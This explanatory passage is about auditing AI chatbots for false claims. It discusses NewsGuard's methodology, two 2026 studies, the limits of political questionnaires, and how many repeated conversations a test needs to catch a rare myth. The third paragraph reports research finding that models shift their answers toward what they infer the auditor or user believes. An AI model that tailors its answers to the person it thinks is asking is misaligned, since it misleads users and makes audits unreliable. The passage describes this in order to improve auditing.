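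NewsGuard's figure reflects how chatbots handle the questions most likely to produce errors, so it doesn't mean that a third of all chatbot answers are false. The company chose claims that were spreading at the time and posed as a propagandist in a third of its prompts. The result also depends on NewsGuard's judgment of what is false, which is easy to accept for an invented quotation and harder to accept for a claim about an ongoing war.

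Two 2026 studies measure other parts of the problem. Lee and colleagues tested models on economic findings, and Pan and colleagues tested them on disputed facts. Both compared the models' answers with published evidence, which the companies' political tests do not do. But each study covers a narrow type of question, and Pan and colleagues asked the models to answer from memory, while many deployed chatbots can search.

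Questionnaires that place a chatbot on a political scale are less useful for measuring truthfulness, because many of their items ask about values and have no correct answer. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* reports that models shift their answers towards what they infer the questioner believes. This could also distort a test of facts if the prompts sound as if a fact-checker wrote them. An auditor could check for this by wording each question as several kinds of user would, including one who plainly believes the myth being tested.

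Auditors also have to repeat their questions. A chatbot matched to American opinion in 2021 would have said that the Earth is flat about one time in ten, so a test that asked once would miss it 90% of the time. The chance of missing it in $n$ independent conversations is $0.9^n$, so an auditor would need 29 conversations to bring that chance below 5%. If a chatbot repeated a myth in one reply in a thousand, the auditor would need about 3,000.
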